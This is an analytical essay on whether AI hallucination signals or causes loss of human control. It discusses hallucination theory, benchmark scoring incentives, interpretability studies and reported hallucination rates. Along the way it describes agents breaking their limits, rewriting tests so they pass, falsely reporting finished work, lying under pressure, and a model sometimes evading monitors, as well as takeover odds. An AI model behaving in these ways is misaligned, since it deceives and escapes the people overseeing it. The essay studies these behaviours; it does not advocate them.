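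This is a serious reply to the cause claim, but the comparison with human mistakes has limits. When one engineer misreads a dial, engineers in other control rooms don't usually misread theirs at the same moment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents sharing a model might fail in the same way at once, though it found little evidence of such correlated failures in deployed systems. If one model ran a hundred grids, a false belief about a common type of transmission line could cause a hundred power cuts in one afternoon. Shah and colleagues also define a mistake as a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, which doesn't easily fit an agent that works all day from one false belief.

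Their remedies also depend on companies using them. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected companies to take basic precautions, but in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), they admitted that they had been too confident about this.

### People can still stop a hallucinating agent

A developer who finds that an agent has a false belief about a database can stop it, correct it and restore the records. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about the incidents of 2026, in which agents broke out of the limits set for them. According to The Indian Express's summary of their view, the agents were still trying to do the tasks people had given them, humans could intervene, and there was little evidence that the agents had persistent goals of their own. A stronger claim of loss of control would, according to the newspaper, need more evidence that agents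 pursue their own goals, resist attempts to stop them or repeatedly break through controls, and an ordinary hallucination is not evidence of any of these.

The argument is fairly strong against the cause claim, at least against the idea that hallucination would cause a *lasting* loss of control. It doesn't address the symptom claim, because a chatbot's invention of a court case could still reveal what its training reinforced, even if the chatbot is very easy to turn off.

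Being able to stop an agent also helps only if people can do it in time. An opinion piece on military AI, Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, proposes a test that doesn't depend on what the system intended. People must detect the problem, decide what to do, deliver the intervention and confirm that it worked, all before the harm becomes unacceptable:

t(detect) + t(decide) + t(deliver) + t(confirm) < t(harm).

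If they can't, control has failed for that operation. The developer in the database example fails this test because the deletion takes a second and finishes before the developer has read the log. Cancelling the agent's next command doesn't restore the deleted customer records.

An agent's honest error can cause harm before people or safeguards stop it. According to *AI's real danger is not the future* in The Indian Express, the coding agent Claude Code was clearing a software cache for a project that keeps digital records of historic inscriptions in Bengaluru. A quoting error caused its command to delete files instead. For four minutes the agent did not recognise that its own command was the cause, and when it tried to stop the process, its safety system blocked it twice. The project lost about 15% of its records. But the agent was trying to cooperate, most of the records survived, and nobody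 had to overcome resistance from the agent to save them, so the incident was very different from the scenarios that Uuk and colleagues assess.

Detection may be the slowest part of the response. The Safety Report describes automation bias, the tendency to trust automated outputs too much and to discount evidence against them. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. An agent that falsely reports success delays detection further, because t(detect) then lasts until someone notices the damage independently.

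The remaining argument is that people can usually stop a hallucinating agent eventually. That is enough for a database with a good backup, but it is much less reassuring for a power grid or a weapon, where a single action may do most of the damage.

### Unreliable agents would be bad at taking over

A takeover would be a long and difficult task, with many people trying to prevent it. If it took 200 steps, and an agent got each one right 99% of the time but could not recover from errors, it would succeed about 13% of the time. An agent that invents file names and misreads tool results would also have trouble keeping a secret. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the behaviour of "rogue" agents became public while the agents were "still far from causing serious harm and incompetent at hiding their traces".

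In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) make a more philosophical version of this argument. They see a contradiction in the idea of an all-powerful general intelligence that can't recognise when following an order literally has become absurd. A person whose plan keeps failing can step back and ask whether it makes sense, but language models, they argue, are "plot extenders" that carry on whatever the context has begun. On this view, an agent that seems to have gone rogue has only reached the limits of its generality.

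Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that agents are bad at questioning their plans. *Beyond pass@1* attributed some failures on long tasks to persistence in a wrong hypothesis. But an agent that is bad at this could still be very good at breaking into computers. Narayanan and Kapoor now say they underplayed "jaggedness", the unevenness of AI abilities, and so underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. And if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, an agent could understand that people would find its plan absurd and continue anyway.

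A low success rate is also less reassuring when many agents try. If 50 copies each had an independent 13% chance, at least one would succeed about 99.9% of the time. This assumes that failed attempts don't alert anyone, which is unlikely. Unreliability therefore probably helps more by exposing bad agents early than by making success impossible.

The argument refutes only the cruder idea that a model which makes things up is already partway to seizing power. It leaves the symptom claim standing, because today's hallucinations can reveal something about training even if the models that hallucinate could never take over anything. Nor does it refute the cause claim, since in an accident the danger comes from the model's unreliability.

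The protection that unreliability provides also shrinks as agents improve. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated "while still pursuing goals misaligned with user intent".

### A term that covers every error

The last argument is about the definition of loss of control. Stix and colleagues worry that without a clear definition, people will end up "crying wolf" over events that fall short of loss of control, and the public and policymakers might then dismiss the real danger as "a remote, impalpable, and speculative threat". Stix and colleagues also fear that a muddled definition would make genuine early warnings harder to identify.

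Suppose a regulator receives 100,000 reports of "loss of control" in a year, nearly all about hallucinations and ten about agents that resisted an order to stop. If its staff have time to read only 1,000 reports, chosen at random, they have about a 10% chance of seeing any of the ten.

According to the Indian Express, Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that terms like "deceptive", "scheming" and "rogue" can lead readers to assume intentions that an AI system's behaviour doesn't establish. "Loss of control" can do the same. A reader who hears that a company lost control of its agent may imagine that the agent escaped, even if it only got an address wrong.

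One reply is that the broad usage is normal in safety engineering. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* explains that STAMP, the accident model behind the STPA method, attributes safety problems to a loss of control somewhere in a system's control structure. A valve that sticks open can qualify, so the term does not imply rebellion. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write about "loss-of-control incidents" whose harms they consider relatively small.

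The regulator could also solve its difficulty by asking whoever files a report to state how much harm occurred and whether the agent resisted, and then reading the reports of resistance first. The opinion piece in Eurasia Review similarly separates an incorrect recommendation, an unauthorised action, a failed intervention and a system that nobody can bring back under control. A broad term loses much less information when it is divided into levels like these, but otherwise Stix and colleagues' worry seems justified and a narrow term is safer.

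The choice of term doesn't affect the symptom and cause claims, because both are about what hallucination indicates or causes. Stix and colleagues, for example, would class the deleted database as only a deviation, the mildest of their three degrees, yet they also hold that a pure malfunction could one day set off something far more severe.

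## Whether hallucination and misaligned action share a cause

Hallucinations are evidence of wrong aims if they come from training that rewarded models for stating things they had reason to doubt, but not if they come from ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe both kinds of cause in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that pre-training makes some false statements statistically hard to avoid, and that later training doesn't remove them because developers score models in a way that rewards guessing.

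### From writing statements to judging them

The first part of the argument compares writing with an easier task, labeling statements as valid or invalid. Half of the statements are true and come from the training text, and the other half are chosen at random from all the plausible falsehoods. Any language model can do this task, because it assigns a probability to every text. It labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods.

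Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_iiv is the share of the pile that the program mislabels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the total probability of statements above the threshold under the model and under the training text.

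To see where the factor of 2 comes from, suppose the program wrongly accepts 5% of the falsehoods. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than 5% of its output. Suppose the program also wrongly rejects true statements that make up 5% of the training text. A calibrated model gives texts below the threshold about as much total probability as the training text does, so about 5% of its output falls there too. Nearly all of that 5% is false, because there are few true statements below the threshold and each has a low probability. At least about 10% of the model's output is therefore false, twice the 5% of the pile that the program mislabelled.

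The bound matters only if δ is small, and ordinary pre-training tends to make it small. If a model gave too much or too little probability to everything above the threshold, scaling those probabilities by a single factor would lower the training loss. A model at a minimum of the loss therefore has a δ of about zero, provided it is flexible enough to make that adjustment.

A model makes more errors where valid and invalid statements are harder to tell apart. Spelling follows patterns, so models rarely misspell words. Counting letters also follows a pattern, but some models represent it badly. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 said that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, whereas the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a birthday it never learned, however good it is at reasoning.

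### Facts that appear once

For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If one example were removed at random from the training text, the rest would still contain the same fact unless it had appeared only once. The share of such facts therefore estimates how often a new question will concern a fact that the text never contained. This idea goes back to Alan Turing.

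A calibrated base model answers birthday questions about as often as the training text does. If it hasn't learned a person's birthday, it will nearly always pick one of the 364 wrong dates. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which appear in the text many times.

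The exact bound subtracts some corrections. If sr is the share of examples whose fact appears once and N is the number of examples, then with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With sr at 20%, 364 wrong dates, a billion examples and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least about 19%. With only a million examples, the bound falls to about 8%.

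These results assume error-free training text, so mistakes in real text would probably lead to more hallucination. The results hold even if the text contains many admissions of ignorance, so adding more would not be enough to prevent hallucination. This goes further than the explanation in *Don’t hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?*, which is that an admission of ignorance doesn't look like a real legal brief.

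The definition of a falsehood also matters. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala had no notion of truth apart from the training documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinated whenever it produced a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a true one. The 2025 paper can instead count only false statements as hallucinations.

The proofs apply to any calibrated model that lacks the facts, whatever its aims and even if it has none. So this part of the account explains a failure of ability, but it covers only base models. A program with a list of known answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated in the sense of δ, but no user would mind. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web summary of the paper, also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models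 can abstain. The remaining question is why post-trained models so often don't abstain.

### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

Kalai and colleagues compare models to students taking an exam that doesn't penalise wrong answers. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing a stranger's birthday correctly. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, guessing earns 0.1 points on average. Guessing would still score better than "I don't know" if the chance were 1 in 365.

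"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but its grading guide may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

Their remedy is to state a penalty in the question itself. If the model should answer only when it is more than t confident, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A guess with probability p of being right is then worth

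p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) The 10% guess is now worth 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 points, and guessing breaks even at 75% confidence. The table shows the average value of guessing at several levels of confidence, compared with 0 for "I don't know".

| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) |
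| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 | −8.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested these rules on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more often when the stated threshold was higher, so at least some of their guessing depends on the stated scoring rule.

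But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that a model got fewer than 75% of its attempted answers right. Either the models overestimated their chances, which is a failure of ability, or they kept answering out of habit after the rules had changed, which is closer to having the wrong aim. The scores don't distinguish these explanations.

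The *Nature* paper also shows why developers might not adopt a fix that works. The fix was to have a model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the penalties were stated, it improved the score at every level. Rewarding abstention during training can also help. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports significantly fewer wrong answers when models received moderate rewards for "I don't know".

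None of this shows how much of a released model's hallucination comes from benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues infer the pressure to guess from the scoring rules and from developers' use of scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms. Three of the four worked at OpenAI, and they put much of the blame on tests that the whole field uses. A developer can penalise wrong answers in its own training even if public leaderboards don't.

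The incentive account supports the symptom argument's claim that training produced a disposition users don't want. But it weakens the conclusion that developers are unable to choose a model's dispositions. If a developer rewards guessing and gets a model that guesses, the training worked, and the developer's mistake was in choosing the score.

### Guessing and reward hacking

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) calls this pattern a "reward hacking dynamic", because models learn to maximise apparent confidence and fluency rather than accuracy. Guessing does have the same structure as reward hacking, since in both cases some behaviour scores higher in training than the honest alternative but is less valuable to the people who want the task done.

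R is 0.1 for the 10% guess and 0 for abstaining. If a wrong date does three points' worth of harm, U is −2.6 for guessing and 0 for abstaining. If a coding agent can't fix a bug and instead rewrites the test so that it passes, R might be 1, compared with 0 for admitting failure. But U is negative, because the bug is still there and people have stopped looking for it.

The two behaviours earn reward for different reasons. When the grader is accurate, a guess earns a point only if it is true. A model that learns more facts will therefore raise both R and U, and the conflict between them will shrink as its guesses become more reliable. The rewritten test earns a point because the checker scores it as a real fix. An agent that gets better at rewriting tests this way will raise R without raising U, so greater ability can make the conflict worse.

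Guessing becomes more like reward hacking when the grader is easy to fool. Kalai and colleagues note that several benchmarks use language models as graders, which may sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct. Suppose a grader accepts 30% of such answers. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37 points on average, and nearly three-quarters of that comes from wrong answers the grader accepted. Training on this score would mostly reward sounding right. The same would be true of scores from human raters who don't check citations.

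A model might learn a narrow habit from such rewards, filling in an answer when a question calls for one, or a broad habit of doing whatever gets a high score. The narrow habit would give an agent no reason to disable its monitoring, but the broad one might. (A model might also learn the wrong aim from a correct reward, as the CoinRun agent did in a case of goal misgeneralisation.) The scoring calculation is consistent with both the narrow and broad habits, so one has to examine the models themselves to find out which they learned.

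### Mistaking a familiar name for knowledge

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model out of "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how the features affected one another. They then tested the resulting hypotheses by turning groups of features up or down in the original model.

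When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and replied that it couldn't find a definitive record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. These features seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, and unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

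Lindsey and colleagues also caused a hallucination by turning up the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin. The model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they turned the same features down in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with a word like "Underspecified".

A natural hallucination seemed to work in much the same way. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It had declined without any intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

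The false title looks like the result of misjudging what the model had learned. The model recognised a name, its default refusal weakened, and it produced a plausible title. This explanation doesn't require the false title to serve any goal of the model's.

Lindsey and colleagues say, however, that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Their interventions had to be quite strong to have an effect, and turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. They conclude they have found only part of the mechanism.

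Related work suggests that other models have similar mechanisms, but that these don't simply measure knowledge. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that Ferrando and colleagues found corresponding features in a small Google model, though they tested it only in English. In the post's own test in Arabic, the same model confidently answered "Dubai" for the Eiffel Tower. Steering still worked on this wrong answer, which suggests that the mechanism depends on the model having an answer, correct or not.

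A model can also say it doesn't know something that it does know. In Anthropic's preliminary note *Circuits Updates* (2025), researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It said it didn't know, although it answers correctly by default. Features for role-playing a child had strengthened the "I don't know" response. This is a single example, but it shows that whether a model says it knows something can depend on the character it is playing.

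### When signs of doubt come too late

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on unanswerable questions and comparable answerable ones. The unanswerable questions had no definitive answer, came with a passage that lacked the answer, or required several documents, one of which was missing. They compared each model's strongest tendency to start an answer with its strongest tendency to start an admission of ignorance, just before it wrote its first word. The difference correctly predicted in 97.6% of cases whether the model would answer.

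When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, this difference was larger for the answerable question about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So the models contained some information about which questions they couldn't answer. But on average, they still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to about 5% of the components in a typical model. Components in earlier layers pushed the model towards answering, and later ones pushed it towards abstaining, often too weakly to reverse the decision. Amplifying the later components as much as a thousandfold left the number of false answers largely unchanged, so their weakness does not fully explain the errors.

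A small classifier trained on the activity of these components decided correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did, so the models weren't using some of the information they had. Part of the gain came from questions the model wrongly declined to answer, so the figure doesn't measure how many hallucinations happened because the model didn't use a signal of uncertainty.

Nguyen and colleagues call hallucination "a failure of control rather than of knowledge". They mean the network's control over its own answer, not people's ability to direct or stop the system, so the phrase is not evidence that hallucination is a loss of human control.

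Their result does bear on whether the database agent's failure to list a few rows first was a failure of ability or of aim. That depended partly on whether anything in the model had marked the address as doubtful, and small models answering questions often do contain some such sign of doubt. But Nguyen and colleagues don't show that training taught the models to override it. The components might simply combine the evidence badly, which would be a failure of ability to use information the model had.

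### Statements that contradict what a model seems to believe

If a model gives the true answer in other circumstances, ignorance can't explain its false statement. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a test to separate such cases from ordinary errors. The paper defines lying as stating something one believes to be false, with the intent that someone accept it as true. The test measures accuracy by whether the model's belief matches the facts, and honesty by whether its statement matches its belief.

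One of their propositions is that the American poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, which is true. Suppose a model says so when asked neutrally, but denies it when its user wants a more flattering press statement. That model is accurate but has lied. A second model that sincerely gave the wrong answer both times would be inaccurate but honest. A benchmark based only on the press statement would give both models the same score.

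The test has about 1,500 such examples. Each includes a "pressure prompt", which gives the model a reason to say something false, and neutral questions about the same fact. Ren and colleagues ask the main question three times without pressure, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief and don't count its statement as a lie. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure:

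- getting the model to deny a widely documented fact;
- giving it facts privately and encouraging it to tell the user something else;
- having it defend a falsehood that it has already stated;
- having it invent or alter statistics;
- asking it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods;
- asking it outright for disinformation.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models from early 2025 or before, all since replaced by newer ones. They list lying rates for ten of them, ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). If lying under pressure came from ignorance, one would expect it to fall as models learned more.

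Two more results support the view that these models had the relevant knowledge. When Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its previous answer had been true, its reply agreed with their classification 83.6% of the time. Telling two older Llama models to be honest raised their honesty scores by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points. An instruction to be honest can't give a model a fact it lacks, although it might make the model more willing to say that it doesn't know.

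However, the lying rates do not directly measure misalignment with the user. Ren and colleagues write the intent to mislead into their prompts and do not check whether the model has that intent. A model that writes disinformation on request has done what the user wanted, even if its developer would object, so some of these lies are better described as excessive obedience. An agent that lies on its operator's orders is still dangerous, but the danger is different from that of an agent deceiving its operator.

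MASK also helps classify the guesses that Kalai and colleagues describe. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. The model was bluffing rather than lying or sincerely mistaken, because by MASK's rules a model this inconsistent has no belief about the birthday. The incentive and circuit studies don't settle whether bluffing comes from bad self-assessment or from rewarded guessing.

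### Claims of work that an agent did not do

Of everyday hallucinations, false reports of finished work come closest to misaligned action, because they concern the agent's own conduct and mislead the person overseeing it. Their causes vary. An agent makes an honest mistake if it reports that it has updated a service because a health check passed, without realising that the old version is still running. If an agent reports passing tests but its log contains no test run, a misleading result can't explain the false report. The agent may still have lost track of what it did, especially on a long task.

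The scoring calculation applies to such reports with one change. Suppose training gives one point for a report of success that the grader accepts and nothing for an honest report of failure. If the grader catches a false report with probability q and subtracts L points when it does, a false report is worth

(1 − q) − q × L.

With no penalty, a false report raises an agent's expected score unless the grader catches every one. With a penalty of 3 points, it does so only if the grader catches fewer than a quarter. In the birthday example, a model can raise its expected score by learning more, because the score depends on whether its answer is right. The score for a false report depends on whether the grader notices, so an agent could raise it by becoming more convincing. A developer who raised the penalty without improving the checks might therefore reward the agent for hiding its failures better.

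This makes it useful to know whether false reports are becoming rarer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 54,000 internal coding-agent tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. The overview doesn't give a separate rate for false claims of completed work, which could have fallen by more than half or hardly at all.

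OpenAI also built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from its pre-training data to how it graded the model during reinforcement learning. That fits the view that rewards shape such behaviour, but it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

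The improvement could be smaller than it appears from the flags. OpenAI says that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when researchers told it to. If the monitors rely partly on the chain of thought, some misbehaviour might now go unflagged. OpenAI replies that most of this evidence comes from adversarial tests and that Astra violates restrictions less often overall. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, an outside commentary, suggests that some of the apparently better-aligned behaviour may be a warning sign.

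### Which hallucinations share a cause

Hallucinations about facts that a model never learned, or learned badly, don't share a cause with misaligned action. The evidence so far suggests the same is true of the paper that Claude 3.5 Haiku attributed to Karpathy. The model misjudged what it knew, which gives little reason to expect resistance to a shutdown command. If the database agent deleted customer records because someone had mislabelled the address, its mistake doesn't share a cause with misaligned action either.

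Bluffing and misaligned action partly share a cause, which is that training can reward something other than what people want. How worrying this is depends on what the grader rewards. If it rewards only true answers, bluffing should become less common as the model's knowledge improves. If it also rewards false answers that sound right, training teaches the model to mislead whoever checks its work, which is reward hacking in the full sense.

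An agent's false statements are most likely to share a cause with misaligned action when it lies to the people it works for, or reports work that it had good evidence it hadn't done. For example, the database agent might write that it had checked the rows for real customers when it had run no such query and could still see the log. Training that rewarded reassuring reports would explain that statement, whereas a gap in the agent's knowledge of the database would not. The same training could also reward an agent for concealing that it had exceeded its permissions.

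Nobody has shown what share of hallucinations falls into each group. Most of the challenged reports that Yang and colleagues collected were overstatements, which can come from carelessness or from training that rewards them. A more direct test would be to change the reward for one behaviour and measure the other. For example, a developer could train a model to abstain when asked about obscure birthdays, then check whether it also made fewer false claims about its own work and stayed within its permissions more often. If only its answers about birthdays improved, the behaviours would probably have separate causes, or the training would have taught a habit too narrow to affect the others.

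## How far hallucination can be contained, and whether the same measures would hold a misaligned agent

Models hallucinate less than they did in late 2025. How much less depends on the test, because almost every test calculates its "hallucination rate" differently.

### What the published rates count

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 difficult factual questions to language models without giving them any documents or tools. The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The instructions tell each model to answer only if it is confident, and another model grades the reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies in those four groups, then

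hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

The rate is calculated only over the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so GPT-5's 81% doesn't mean that 81% of its answers were false. It got 39% of the questions right and gave a wrong answer to 81% of the other 61%, which is about 49% of all the questions.

OpenAI's own figures look far lower. According to the news site AIgazine, OpenAI's system card (the safety document published with a model) reported that about 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, down from 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. But 5.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses contained at least one major error, because a response can contain many claims. The prompts imitated ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which are much easier than questions chosen to defeat the best models. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used real conversations that users had flagged, as the blogger thezvi notes in *GPT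 5.5*. A model would presumably do worse on those than on typical conversations.

The same results can also produce several error rates. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, summarises the results of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on ECLeKTic, a multilingual test built from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. The model was wrong on 12.1% of the questions and "Unsure" on 55.2%. If it got the remaining 32.7% right, its error rate was 12.1% of all questions, 18% of those it didn't get right, or 27% of those it tried to answer. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, the same model got 70.2% right, but that figure doesn't show how many of the other replies were false and how many admitted ignorance.

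Anthropic does not publish one overall hallucination rate. CCStartup (2026) lists four measures used for Claude Opus 4.7: factual hallucination, "input hallucination", willingness to correct a user's false premise, and the MASK test of honesty under pressure. Input hallucination, which includes making up the contents of a file or pretending to have a tool, is the closest of the four to the database agent's mistake. A low hallucination rate on a quiz about law or medicine is weak evidence that a model avoids input hallucination.

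### Answering more or erring less

AA-Omniscience is the most useful record of change because the company behind it, Artificial Analysis, keeps testing new models. Its main score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. The best score in the 2025 paper was 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro soon raised it to 13, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported, and according to Artificial Analysis the best score had reached 33 by April 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra led with 44.

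The table below adds results from Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* and from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised test. Some entries are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy, hallucination rate or net score.

| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
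| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% | 23% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | 51% | 7% | 42% | 15% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |

Within about a year, the share of the questions that OpenAI's models got wrong fell from about 49% for GPT-5 to about 37% for GPT-5.5 and about 19% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's hallucination rate still looks bad, at 51% (or 54%, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*), because the rate doesn't account for the model's increased knowledge.

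The rate can also make a model look more reliable than its users would find it. Claude 4.5 Haiku's 26% is less than a third of GPT-5's 81%, but more than half of each model's definite answers were wrong. Haiku produced fewer falsehoods mainly because it answered far fewer questions.

Astra answers more questions than Argon and, out of every 100, gets 12 more right and about 12 more wrong. Their scores are therefore nearly equal if a wrong answer loses one point. If it loses three, as under one of the scoring rules that Kalai and colleagues proposed, Argon scores about 29 and Astra about 6. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, Astra leads by 12 points. Which model is more reliable therefore depends on how much a mistake harms the person using it.

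Developers can make a model more or less likely to abstain. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, so it gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

A very low hallucination rate may mean only that a model hardly ever answers. In 2025, a program that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36 models. In September 2026, the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that can't have known many of the answers. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, a 2024 paper, avoids this problem by using two measures: the share of a model's abstentions that were justified and, of the questions it would have got wrong, the share it declined. A program that declines every question does perfectly on the second measure but badly on the first, unless it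 knows nothing.

Even two versions of one test don't give comparable rates. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores, but Argon's hallucination rate was 15% on the old version and 4% on the new one. The best models are still far from reliable at recalling facts, as Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) concludes from Carbon's leading score of 54. But most of Carbon's missing points come from questions it didn't answer, and it gave a false answer to only about one question in twenty.

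### Preventing the false belief

Some measures aim to stop a model from forming or stating a false belief. The simplest is to ask it to abstain when it lacks evidence. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested this on 50 items with three older models. The instruction alone brought hallucination to zero in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but both declined 10% of the items they could have answered. GPT-3.5-turbo still hallucinated on 6% of items. A combined method lowered this to 4%, but the model remained vulnerable to contradictory evidence.

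Scoring, which Kalai and colleagues blamed for encouraging guesses, is also starting to change. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience now counts for 10% of the score in the company's main ranking of models, and avoiding hallucination for another 5%. Suppose a model gets half the questions right and 10% wrong, and declines the rest. One more guess would raise its expected score only if the guess had more than about a 56% chance of being right. Agents can also be given an equivalent of "I don't know". In one of the company's tests of office work, an agent can call a tool that abandons the task and gives a reason, which it should use only if the task is impossible.

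Developers can also ground a model's answers in documents. Software searches a collection, puts the relevant passages into the model's input and asks it to answer from them. The model then reads the answer instead of recalling it, so grounding should help most with obscure facts such as birthdays. It doesn't help if the document is wrong, and the model may still misread it. Artificial Analysis runs a legal benchmark in which agents have the source documents, and it gives no credit for work containing a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement. Jackson and colleagues add that a model needs some knowledge of its own to search well and must recognise when it doesn't know something. A model that is wrongly sure of an answer may never search.

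Another measure is to have something else check the model's claims. *Hallucination Mitigation Using Agentic AI Natural Language-Based Frameworks* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) tested this with 310 prompts designed to provoke hallucinations, such as a request for evidence of an underwater kingdom ruled by intelligent corals. GPT-3.5-turbo answered, and GPT-4o then reviewed the answer twice. The first reviewer gave the second its estimate of how much was hallucinated and its reasons. Hallucination scores fell from stage to stage. But the score partly measures how often a text labels its content as fictional, and the reviewers' job included adding such labels, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The scores also came from another language model.

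Gosmar and Dahl describe an earlier study that is easier to interpret. One agent wrote a blog post about an invented Danish artist called Flipfloppidy, and another reviewed it for factual errors. Most models treated the artist as real. Over 4,900 runs, the stronger models identified the hallucination almost perfectly and successfully revised the text after feedback in 85% to 100% of cases.

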